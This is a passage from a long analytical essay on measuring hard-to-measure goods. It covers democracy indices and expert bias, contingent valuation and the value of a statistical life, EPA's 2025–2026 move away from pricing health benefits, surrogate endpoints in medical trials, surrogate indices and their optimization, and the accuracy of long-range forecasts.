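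Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators make a similar complaint in a commentary in the report. They stand by the data but call some of the conclusions overstated. Between 2024 and 2025, the average country's liberal democracy score fell only from 0.374 to 0.372, and 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. The United States was the main exception. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.57, its largest one-year drop since the data begin in 1789. Lower expert ratings of media freedom and of Congress's willingness to check the president account for most of the drop. V-Dem reassesses the quality of elections only in election years, so the American score for 2025 still reflects the 2024 election.

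The commentary also helps explain why the two kinds of evidence diverged. Where countries still hold elections, experts' ratings of those elections have stayed roughly level on average, which agrees with Little and Meng. The decline began in freedom of expression and association, for which there are few good counts. More recently, fewer countries have had elected rulers, largely because of coups in places such as Mali, Niger and Myanmar. Coups can be identified without relying on experts' sense of the political mood, so at least this part of the decline is real.

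### Telling bias from decline

Researchers could test whether experts' standards have changed by asking them to rate the same descriptions of fictional countries several years apart. A fictional country can't become less democratic, so if its ratings fell, the experts must have become stricter. Researchers could also give experts descriptions of real countries in 2005 and 2025 without names or dates. This would work less well for famous cases, which experts would recognize. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts who rate recent years to rate selected earlier dates as well, going back to 1900. That gives them a wider frame of reference, though they still know which year they are rating.

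Little and Meng suggest collecting systematic data on government ownership of the media and on attacks on judicial independence, which could help check expert ratings. If experts lower a country's score for press freedom in the same years that its government buys up newspapers, expert bias becomes a less likely explanation for the lower score.

V-Dem's experts don't record the facts behind their ratings. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose that AI models compile referenced background information for each country and year, which the experts would then check and rank. Other researchers could see what a low rating was based on and dispute it. However, the models might draw on the same news coverage that may have influenced the experts. If journalists report more abuses because they have become better at finding them, a longer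 list of abuses doesn't show that governments behave worse.

None of these tests would settle what democracy is. In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, the philosopher Crasnow (2025) examines the dispute and argues that a measure of a contested concept should be judged by how well its use fits with scientific practice, as researchers gradually improve the concept and the measure together. This is a sensible description of how measures improve, but fitting in with other research offers little protection against a bias that most researchers share.

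### What a popular government could neglect

Many things relevant to legitimacy can be measured at least roughly, including whether a leader has broken a term limit, how many people vote and, if researchers allow for people's fear of answering honestly, whether they support their rulers. Experts can compare press freedom in Norway and Belarus with confidence, though they are less reliable on small changes over a decade. Whether a government has the right to rule remains a matter for argument. In 2024 Britain's Labour Party won 63 per cent of the seats in the House of Commons with 34 per cent of the vote. People disagree about whether this result gave the government a mandate for major changes, even though they accept the figures.

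A government that tried to maximize its measured approval could neglect whatever its supporters don't notice or don't mind losing. It could spend money on benefits just before each survey and leave the cost to people too young to be surveyed. It could weaken courts that protect unpopular minorities, or journalists who report bad news. Its popularity could still be real. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele has had approval ratings above 80 per cent while the police have arrested more than 80,000 people under emergency powers introduced in 2022. Murders have fallen sharply, so much of the approval is probably sincere. But household polls leave out people in prison, some of whom are innocent.

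## Putting prices on goods that have no market

To decide whether cleaner air is worth $50 million, officials need to express its value and its cost in the same unit, and they usually choose money. Unlike coal and steel, clear skies and a lower chance of dying have no market price, so economists estimate what people would pay for them. Approval ratings can't replace these estimates, because people can approve of almost anything that costs them nothing.

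Economists using revealed preference methods infer what people will pay for a good from what they do. If a house in a clean district sells for $10,000 more than an identical one in a smoky district, the difference suggests what buyers will pay for clean air. In 2005, the economists Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone used this idea to estimate that American air pollution rules of the 1970s had raised house values in the most heavily regulated counties by $45 billion.

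Economists use stated preference methods to estimate values that house prices can't reveal, such as how much someone in Ohio would pay to protect sea otters in Alaska that he will never see. These methods involve asking people directly. In contingent valuation, the best-known of them, researchers use a survey to describe a change, such as a programme to prevent oil spills, and ask people what they would pay for it or whether they would vote for it at a given price.

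### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $130 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $13 million the value of a statistical life. It equals each person's payment divided by the reduction in risk ($130 ÷ 1/100,000).

Economists can use wages to estimate the value of preventing one death. If a job carries an extra yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000 and pays $1,300 more a year than a similar safe job, the implied value is $13 million. This estimate may be wrong because workers may not know the risks or may have no safer offer, and the people who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than most.

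The name "value of a statistical life" misleads people. The figure describes what people will pay to reduce small risks when nobody knows whose life will be saved. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from the American research institute Resources for the Future, stresses that it is not the value of a human life. The figure doesn't imply that anyone would accept $13 million to die, or that a rescue team should give up on a trapped miner once the cost passes that amount.

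American agencies set their own values for a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase reflects inflation and rising real incomes. The Environmental Protection Agency has long recommended $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or roughly $11.5 million in 2024 prices before any adjustment for income growth. It derived the figure from 26 studies, 21 based on wages and 5 on surveys.

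Agencies also have to decide whether everyone's risk counts the same. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled its value of a statistical life for people under 18, to as much as $26 million. It withdrew that guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. More wage data could not have settled whether children's risk should count for more, because children don't earn wages and their parents pay for their safety.

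### From the Exxon Valdez to the Deepwater Horizon

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Fishermen could document lost income, but most Americans who cared about the damage had never been there. The state hired a team including the economists Richard Carson and Michael Hanemann to estimate, in dollars, how much these Americans valued what was lost.

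The team's interviewers visited 1,043 people across the country, showed them maps and photographs, and described a plan to prevent a similar spill over the next ten years by having ships escort tankers through the sound. They gave each person one of four prices for the plan, from $10 to $120, to be paid as a one-off tax, and asked whether they would vote for it. About 67 per cent said yes at $10 and 34 per cent at $120. Follow-up questions with higher or lower prices helped the team estimate the median, the price at which support would fall to half. The median was about $31 per household, or $2.8 billion for the country.

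The team chose the median to be cautious. A later analysis by the same researchers used the average, which gives more weight to people willing to pay a lot, and reached about $7.2 billion. Exxon had agreed in 1991 to a $900 million civil settlement with the federal and Alaskan governments, so no court ruled on either figure.

Exxon paid for research criticizing the method, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing future spills, asked a panel for advice. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both winners of the Nobel prize in economics, led it. In 1993 the panel concluded that such surveys could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process", provided that researchers met strict conditions. The main ones were these:

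- Interview a random sample of the population, preferably in person.
- Ask what people would pay to prevent damage, not what they would accept as compensation for it.
- Put the question as a yes-or-no vote on a tax.
- Describe the programme accurately, and remind people of similar places that remain unharmed and of other uses for their money.
- Let people decline to vote, and ask them to explain their answers.
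- Choose the option that gives a lower figure when in doubt.
- Show that people would pay more to prevent greater damage.

After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a larger team that included Carson and Hanemann spent about three years designing a new survey. Trained interviewers questioned the first respondents face to face, and others answered by post. The survey described a programme that would prevent similar damage over the next 15 years, and asked respondents whether they would vote for it if it meant paying a stated one-off tax. Some read about a smaller set of injuries, including oiled marshes and dead birds, and others read a longer list that also included animals such as deep-water corals.

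Richard Bishop and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2017. The average household would pay at least $136 to prevent the smaller set of injuries and $153 to prevent the larger one, which came to $17.2 billion for the country. In a settlement the year before, BP had agreed to pay up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. The governments had based their claim mainly on the cost of restoring the Gulf, so the two totals don't measure the same thing.

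### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The panel's last condition responded to an experiment. In 1992 William Desvousges and colleagues, with funding from Exxon, asked shoppers in malls near Atlanta what they would pay for nets to cover oil ponds in which migrating birds were drowning. The researchers told some shoppers that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000.

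| Birds saved | Average payment | Payment per thousand birds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $40.00 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $3.90 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $0.44 |

It is hard to believe that the first 2,000 birds are worth $80 and the next 198,000 only $8, even though people may reasonably care less about each extra bird. Economists call this weak response to quantity scope insensitivity. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people picture one helpless bird soaked in oil and answer according to how strongly they feel about that picture. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had earlier argued that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction. In both explanations, the survey measures a real attitude, but multiplying the answers by the number of households doesn't give the value of the birds.

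Defenders of contingent valuation blamed the study's design. The shoppers filled in a questionnaire without an interviewer and had to name a sum instead of voting on one. The questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so anyone thinking in percentages would have seen little difference between them. These flaws are serious, and they also show how much the answers depend on wording, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single dollar figure.

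### Hausman and Carson

The economist Jerry Hausman, who had edited a volume of the Exxon-funded criticism, criticized contingent valuation again in 2012 in an article subtitled *From Dubious to Hopeless*. He made three main complaints. People overstate what they would pay. They demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, although economic theory usually predicts a small difference. And their answers vary too little with the size of the good. He concluded that having no number was better than using one from contingent valuation, and that governments should rely on experts and elected representatives instead.

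Hausman wanted surveys to pass a stricter test than showing that people will pay more for a larger improvement. Suppose people would pay $50 to clean up one lake and, once it is clean, $40 to clean up a second. They should pay about $90 for both. If they offer only $55 for both, an agency could get a much larger total by asking about the lakes one at a time. Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train ran such a test in 2015 on improvements to rivers and lakes, and found that the separate payments added up to about three times the payment for all the improvements together.

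Replying to Hausman in the same journal, Carson argued that the failures came mostly from badly designed surveys, and that people's answers usually do respond to scope when researchers explain the good clearly and make the payment credible. In a 1996 review of 83 studies, he and his colleagues had found that survey values were on average about 0.89 times the values inferred from behaviour. But researchers can make such comparisons only for goods that people use, such as fishing sites and parks. They can't validate a survey about sea otters that respondents will never see, and surveys are most needed for goods of that kind.

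Evidence on exaggeration is also less damning than Hausman suggested. A 2005 analysis of 28 studies by James Murphy and colleagues found that hypothetical payments were typically about 1.35 times real ones, though some were many times larger. In 2013 Christian Vossler and Sharon Watson compared a survey with an actual referendum in Massachusetts on a tax for open space and housing. The survey predicted votes well among people who believed their answers might influence policy.

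The Deepwater Horizon survey passed the panel's scope test, because people who read the longer list were willing to pay more. But the difference was only $17, and nobody knows how large it should have been, since that depends on how much people care about corals when the programme already covers marshes. The best surveys show that millions of people would give up some money to protect places they will never visit, but they don't measure the total precisely enough for a court to treat $17.2 billion as more than a starting point.

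### Objections to pricing as such

Some philosophers would object to these figures even if every survey were perfect. Mark Sagoff asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley beside Sequoia National Park. Most said they would happily visit the resort, and few wanted to hike there if it stayed wild. Yet nearly all thought the government should not allow it to be built. They wanted to ski as consumers, but as citizens they had a view about what the country should protect. Sagoff thinks it is a mistake to treat that view as a desire with a price, because the right response to a citizen's argument is to consider whether it is correct.

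Elizabeth Anderson makes a similar objection to inferring the value of life from wages. A father who takes a dangerous job to feed his children is meeting a responsibility, so his choice doesn't show that he places a low value on his life. She thinks people can express values such as respect for life or nature only by deliberating together, which private purchases don't let them do.

The usual reply is that a good without a price often counts for nothing. If an official adds up the costs and benefits of a resort and leaves out the value of the wild valley, the total is the same as if the valley were worthless. Surveys that ask how people would vote on a tax also let them answer partly as citizens. Sagoff's students could have voted to pay for protecting Mineral King without wanting to go there. But the amount they'd pay wouldn't show whether they were right.

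Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. In the standard economic model, if a person has wealth w and risk of death p, and gets no utility from money after death, the value of a statistical life is

u(w) / ((1 − p) × u′(w)),

where u(w) is the person's utility when alive and u′(w) is the extra utility of one more dollar. A dollar matters less to a rich person, so the denominator is smaller and the value larger. In 1995 economists writing for the UN's climate panel used $1.5 million for a death in rich countries and $150,000 for one in the poorest, and delegates from developing countries protested.

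American agencies avoid the worst of this by applying one national average to rich and poor alike. Wellbeing-adjusted life years avoid it by counting satisfaction instead of dollars. The objection is a good reason to correct the price but a weaker reason to have none, since leaving a health benefit unpriced would not help poor families who live beside a power plant if officials then ignored the harm to their lungs.

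People refuse some trades because they find the offer itself improper, as in Raz's example of being offered money to spend a month away from one's spouse. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village, whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby, and 51 per cent said yes. When the researchers offered several thousand dollars a year per person, only 25 per cent said yes. Many residents had apparently seen accepting the site as a public duty, and the money made it seem like a bad bargain or a bribe.

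Philip Tetlock and colleagues found a similar reaction to officials. When participants read about a hospital director choosing between saving a child's life and saving the hospital a million dollars, they disapproved of him if he thought about it for a long time, even if he then chose the child. But a hospital with a fixed budget has to make such choices, and so does a highway agency. If the agency turns down a crash barrier that would cost $20 million per life saved, it has valued a statistical life at less than $20 million, even if it avoids some disapproval by not stating a figure.

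### What EPA did when it stopped pricing health

Recent EPA decisions show what happens when an agency leaves a good unpriced. Fine particles (PM2.5) and ozone contribute to early deaths, and for decades the agency put a dollar value on the deaths a rule would prevent. Preventing those deaths has accounted for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. When EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it projected up to 4,500 fewer early deaths and $46 billion in net benefits in 2032.

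In June 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal all limits on greenhouse gases from fossil-fuel power plants. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Proposed Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards* (2025) still put a price on the health effects of the other pollutants those plants release. The totals cover 2026 to 2047, and a higher discount rate gives less weight to later years.

| Discount rate | Savings for the power sector | Lost health benefits | Net result |
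|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | $19 billion | $130 billion | −$110 billion |
| 7 per cent | $9.6 billion | $76 billion | −$67 billion |

The repeal would do several times more harm than good by EPA's own figures. The Buckeye Institute's *Public Comment on U.S. EPA's Proposed Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Standards* (2025) objected that the $130 billion estimate assumed full compliance with a rule that EPA considered infeasible. The criticism is fair, and the estimate also used the larger of two health figures. But if plants couldn't have complied, they also wouldn't have spent all the money that the repeal was supposed to save them.

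The agency gave carbon dioxide less weight than the particles. It expected the repeal to add 123 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 alone, but put no dollar value on the increase. The summary therefore equates the net benefits "associated with the regulated pollutants" with the cost savings, which has the same effect as pricing the added carbon dioxide at zero.

In January 2026 EPA extended this treatment to fine particles and ozone, in a rule on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) states that the agency "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone", though it will still estimate emissions in tons. The agency continues to express costs in dollars, and expects the rule to save between $34 million and $87 million by 2032, at a 3 per cent discount rate. Over the same years, nitrogen oxide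 emissions could fall by about 765 tons in total or rise by about 220, depending on how many turbines of a new, efficient type companies build. These figures don't show whether the savings are worth the effect on health. Reilly's *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* (2026) calls the decision to finalize a rule without pricing its health benefits "a major break from precedent".

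The agency's stated reason is that its old figures gave "a false sense of precision". For small rules, it had often multiplied each ton of pollution by a national average benefit, although a ton released upwind of Chicago harms more people than one in a desert. It also doubts the estimates of harm where the air already meets federal standards. A spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that the agency would start monetizing again once its models were rigorous enough, and that not monetizing health effects doesn't mean failing to value them. Lee Zeldin, the agency's administrator, wrote that it would still consider lives saved when setting limits (ABC News, 2026).

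Resources for the Future answers that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that expert reviews had repeatedly supported its methods. Studies have found no safe level of fine particles, so further reductions still have value after the standard is met. The report also points out that EPA still gives dollar figures for costs, which are uncertain too. That double standard is hard to defend. If a single figure looks too precise, the agency can publish a wide range, and even a range from $50 million to $500 million would be more informative than no figure.

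But pricing health doesn't always favour regulation. In 2024 EPA tightened its limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants, although it expected $860 million in costs and only $430 million in monetized health and climate benefits, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. Officials evidently gave some weight to benefits they had not priced. EPA reversed the changes in 2026 and chose not to monetize the harm to public health (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2026). Opponents sued, and the National Law Review warned that EPA might issue other major rules before judges decided whether its new treatment of benefits was lawful.

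EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* reports that on 14 September 2026 Zeldin signed the final repeal of most of the power plant standards and proposed to repeal the rest. In its fact sheet, EPA (2026) claims savings of up to $310 billion and describes the remaining requirements as "producing virtually no benefit". The agency had warned in 2025 that higher electricity demand could make both the savings and the harm larger than it had estimated. Outside researchers still estimate the harm. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimates that repealing the power plant and car standards together would add about $780 billion in losses from air pollution, on top of the lost climate benefits.

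The reply about zero prices gets the arithmetic right but oversimplifies how decisions are made. The 2024 mercury rule went ahead although its priced benefits fell short of its costs, and the power plant repeal went ahead after the agency had priced a loss of $110 billion. Officials who have other reasons to act can disregard a price, but publishing it makes a loss easier for voters, journalists and courts to see. The agency made that harder when it stopped publishing the figure.

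A law can also protect a good without pricing it. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national air quality standards that protect public health, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency may not consider costs in setting them. Here Sagoff's citizens have made their judgment through Congress, and health gets far more weight than zero. Such a rule works best when the law names the good in advance. For the many decisions that no such rule covers, federal guidance since 2003 has recommended calculating the break-even point, which is how large an unpriced benefit would have to be to justify the cost. The costs of the 2024 mercury rule exceeded its priced benefits by $430 million, or about 33 statistical lives at $13 million each. Officials could then have debated whether less mercury, arsenic and lead in the air was worth at least that much, without claiming to know its exact price.

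## Outcomes that take years to appear

Deaths are easy to count, but a company testing a treatment for early-stage cancer may wait many years before enough patients have died to show whether it works. Delay is a separate obstacle to measurement, because even a reliable and valid measure can give results too late to guide a decision. Delay also prevents the trial and error that Christiano describes, because neither a person nor an AI system in training can adjust to results that don't exist yet.

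Delay affects which problems people work on. Budish, Roin and Williams (2013) point out in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* that trials are shorter for late-stage cancer treatments than for early-stage treatments or prevention. They find that companies favour the shorter projects. Medical Xpress (2015) reports their estimate that this led to the loss of 890,000 years of life among people diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone. One remedy they analyse is to let companies test drugs on an outcome that appears sooner than death.

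### Surrogates and Prentice's criterion

A surrogate is an early outcome that researchers use to predict a later one. For example, they use tumour size to predict survival. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) explains that surrogates make trials smaller, quicker and cheaper. But a surrogate that predicts the later outcome well among untreated patients can still lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about a treatment.

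In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion to exclude such cases. Let W be the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate and Y the later outcome. The central requirement is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

A surrogate result must predict the patient's outcome, and once someone knows that result, learning which treatment the patient received must not change the prediction.

Suppose a trial uses blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes. Among patients whose pressure ends up at 130, 4 per cent later have a stroke, whether they took the drug or a placebo, and the two groups' stroke rates also match at every other pressure. Blood pressure would then account for the drug's whole effect on strokes. If the rates at 130 were 4 per cent on the placebo and 7 per cent on the drug, the drug would also be affecting strokes in some other way, and it could cause more strokes overall even while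 lowering blood pressure.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for planning trials, describes Prentice's criteria as "of limited usefulness in practice". One difficulty is that checking them requires the late outcomes that the surrogate was supposed to replace. Statisticians now often compare many past trials instead, to see whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also helped patients most. This is a better test than a correlation among patients in one trial, though a new drug may still work differently from earlier ones.

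### Heart drugs that raised the death rate

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are at greater risk of sudden death. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and they had good reason to hope the drugs would save lives. In 1987 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began to test whether they did.

The researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died during an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 of 755 compared with 26 of 743, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers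 kept testing a third drug, moricizine, until 1991. According to Veeva's record of the trial, they stopped that part early too because of excess deaths.

The surrogate had already improved in every patient who entered the main trial, so a doctor who checked only heart rhythms would have counted the drugs as a success. The extra beats may have been a sign of a damaged heart and not a cause of death. In that case suppressing them would do no good, but that alone wouldn't explain why the drugs did harm. Slides from the University of Washington describe another kind of surrogate failure that would explain it, in which a drug has effects that don't pass through the surrogate. The investigators could not identify the mechanism.

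Researchers discovered the harm in less than two years because they counted deaths, and deaths were common among these patients. Finding a similar harm by counting deaths in a healthier population can take decades.

### Finding more cancers

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows how long outcomes can take to appear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 women who were randomly assigned to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read a scan, and helped them find cancers.

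| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5 per cent | 73.8 per cent |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5 per cent | 98.5 per cent |

The rise in detection was statistically significant, but the 12 per cent fall in cancers between screenings was not. The fall amounts to about 11 women, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was not much worse than standard screening on this outcome, and it did.

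None of these results measures mortality. Finding more cancers saves lives only if earlier treatment helps, and some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Detecting more of those would raise the share of cancers found at screening without benefiting the women. Cancers that appear between screenings are probably a better surrogate for mortality, because screening failed to catch them in time. AI also improved the detection of invasive cancers, which is somewhat reassuring.

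Waiting to count deaths might not settle the question, even in a trial of this size. Suppose that 4 in every 1,000 women would die of breast cancer over ten years with standard screening, and that AI prevented a tenth of those deaths. The researchers would expect about 212 deaths with standard screening and 191 with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By then hospitals would also have replaced the tested AI system. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that further rounds of screening will help show the long-term benefits and risks. A health service that must choose now has to rely partly on surrogates.

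### The surrogate index

One surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several early outcomes into a single prediction of the late one. Suppose a government has run an experiment with smaller classes and wants to know the effect on high school graduation before the children are old enough to graduate. It could proceed like this:

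1. Find records of older pupils that include both their early test scores and whether they graduated. The records needn't show the size of their classes.
2. Use these records to estimate how well each early score predicts graduation.
3. Apply the resulting formula to every child in the experiment, which gives each child a predicted chance of graduating.
4. Subtract the average prediction for children in ordinary classes from the average for children in small ones.

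If each extra point in maths predicts a 2-percentage-point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading predicts 1, a programme that adds 3 points in maths and 2 in reading should raise the graduation rate by 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 percentage points.

The method depends on three assumptions. The experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. The early outcomes must together satisfy Prentice's criterion, which means that small classes must affect graduation only in ways that the scores reflect. And the scores must predict graduation equally well for the older pupils and the children in the experiment, an assumption that Athey and colleagues call comparability.

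The researchers tested the index on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, where staff urged participants to take any job they could get, a randomized trial had followed people for nine years and found that the programme raised their average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers built the index with records from Los Angeles, Alameda and San Diego, then tried to predict Riverside's late results from the early ones alone. They compared the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

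| Early data used | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With 18 months of data, the index came very close to the nine-year result. The naive estimate was nearly twice as large because the programme's effect faded. But someone using the index in the 1980s would not have known that 18 months was long enough and nine months was not.

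Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions, since they had the late data. Given 18 months of data, knowing whether someone had been in the programme no longer helped to predict their later employment, as Prentice's criterion requires. But comparability failed, because people in Riverside worked about 1 percentage point less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early records and background. A gap that affects participants and non-participants equally cancels out when one group's employment is subtracted from the other's, which may be why the estimate was still good. Without Prentice's criterion, the same 18 months of data would have fitted anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4, so the estimate's precision comes largely from that assumption.

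The index can underestimate or overestimate long-term effects. When other researchers tried it on nine long-running trials in development economics, it underestimated benefits by 0.05 standard deviations on average, perhaps because the early data missed some of the ways the programmes helped. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how the index can overestimate an effect. People with plenty of free time may use a website heavily this week and still be using it next year, so weekly use predicts long-term use. If a redesign gets busy people to spend longer on the site this week without making them more likely to use it next year, the index will overestimate the redesign's long-term effect. Athey and colleagues recommend building a public library of indices that researchers have checked against real long-term results.

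### When people optimize the index

Online companies have a lot of experience with this problem, because they run thousands of short experiments a year and care about results many months later. At a workshop described in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), 26 specialists from 15 platforms and 4 universities agreed that effects seldom change from good to bad over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for instance, the results after two weeks and after two months led to the same decision 95 per cent of the time.

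Short-term results sometimes reverse over a longer period. Facebook removed some quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and a team that judged the change then would have kept it. After two years they were less active than other users.

One participant at the workshop described how optimization can break a surrogate. Suppose past experiments show that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team that wants to raise day-60 activity could send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but most of the increase would come from people who responded to the notification without liking the product any more than before. Day-7 activity would then stop predicting day-60 activity, much as Goodhart's equation for money failed.

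The GAIN index would be vulnerable in the same way. If California had paid job centres according to predicted nine-year employment, a centre could have placed its clients in temporary jobs that lasted exactly 18 months. Riverside's staff had no such target when researchers collected the data, so the close match doesn't show how the index would perform as a target.

Optimizing an index can also work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to decide which newspaper subscribers should get discounts. Targeting based on the index outperformed the existing policy, while targeting based directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform it. The researchers had already tested discounts of this kind, whereas the weekly notifications were a new way to move the surrogate. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that an index works best for changes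 similar to those in the experiments used to build it, and that some long experiments are still necessary.

### Test scores that fade while benefits appear later

In early education, a surrogate can hide a benefit. In the 1960s researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan, randomly assigned 123 poor Black children to the Perry Preschool programme or to no programme. At age five, 67 per cent of the children in the programme had an IQ of at least 90, compared with 28 per cent of the others. The gap in IQ disappeared within a few years, and an evaluator who looked at IQ in the fourth grade might have called the programme a waste of money. But at age 40 the people who had attended earned more than the others, and fewer of them had been arrested five or more times (36 per cent, compared with 55 per cent).

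Perry was tiny and unusually intensive. Better evidence comes from Boston, which used lotteries to allocate places in its public preschools. Guthrie Gray-Lobe, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters followed more than 4,000 children who applied between 1997 and 2003. Attending preschool had no detectable effect on state test scores, but it raised the share who went straight to college by about 8 percentage points.

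Preschool may have improved things the tests didn't measure, such as self-control or willingness to work. Athey and colleagues give the same reason for doubting that test scores capture all the effects of smaller classes. An index built only from test scores would have predicted almost no benefit in Boston. Adding suspensions and attendance would probably have improved the prediction, but only if someone had thought to record them at the time.

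Fading scores don't guarantee a later benefit. In a randomized study of Tennessee's preschool programme, children who won a place scored higher than those who didn't at the end of the preschool year, but lower by the sixth grade, when they also had more disciplinary problems. Those children are only now becoming adults, so Tennessee's officials have had to decide whether to keep funding the programme without knowing whether its long-term results will resemble those of Boston's.

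### Forecasts over decades

When experiments and early data can't answer a question, people can ask experts for forecasts, but researchers know little about how accurate these are over long periods. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that past forecasts were often too vague to score, or that nobody could find the information needed to check them. Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up study, which was hard to learn from for similar reasons.

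Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, provide some of the best evidence. In 1988 and 1997 they asked forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. They scored the last forecasts in 2022, using Brier scores, where lower is better.

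| Topic | Specialists' average score | Other forecasters' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than other forecasters, and over 10 and 25 years they easily beat a rule of always predicting no change. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage. Accuracy declined with time on both topics, but about 2.5 times as fast for border disputes.

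These results are encouraging but fragile. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and very few countries changed status. Tetlock and colleagues also recalculated the scores under alternative histories. The nuclear specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons by 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The researchers also chose topics that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance.

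Someone choosing a policy also needs to know what effect it would have. A forecast that Pakistan will probably test a bomb doesn't show whether a particular treaty would prevent the test. That would require two forecasts, one with the treaty and one without, and we can only ever observe the outcome of one.

### Effects too distant to estimate

The problem may be insoluble for outcomes that take centuries to appear. The philosopher Christian Tarsney observes in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* that accurate, non-trivial predictions of events more than a century ahead are very hard to find. Yet almost everything people do affects the distant future, if only by changing who meets whom and which children are born. James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If consequences determine whether an act is right, and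 people cannot foresee most consequences, they seem to have no idea which of their acts are right. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many of these unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. The bandit had no more reason to think that sparing the woman would lead to a tyrant than that killing her would. He could therefore ignore both possibilities and consider the woman's life. But Greaves thinks this reply fails when people have conflicting evidence about long-run effects. For example, mosquito nets save children from malaria, but they may also change the size of future populations, which could be good or bad for later generations. The arguments on each side differ, so a donor can't assume that they balance.

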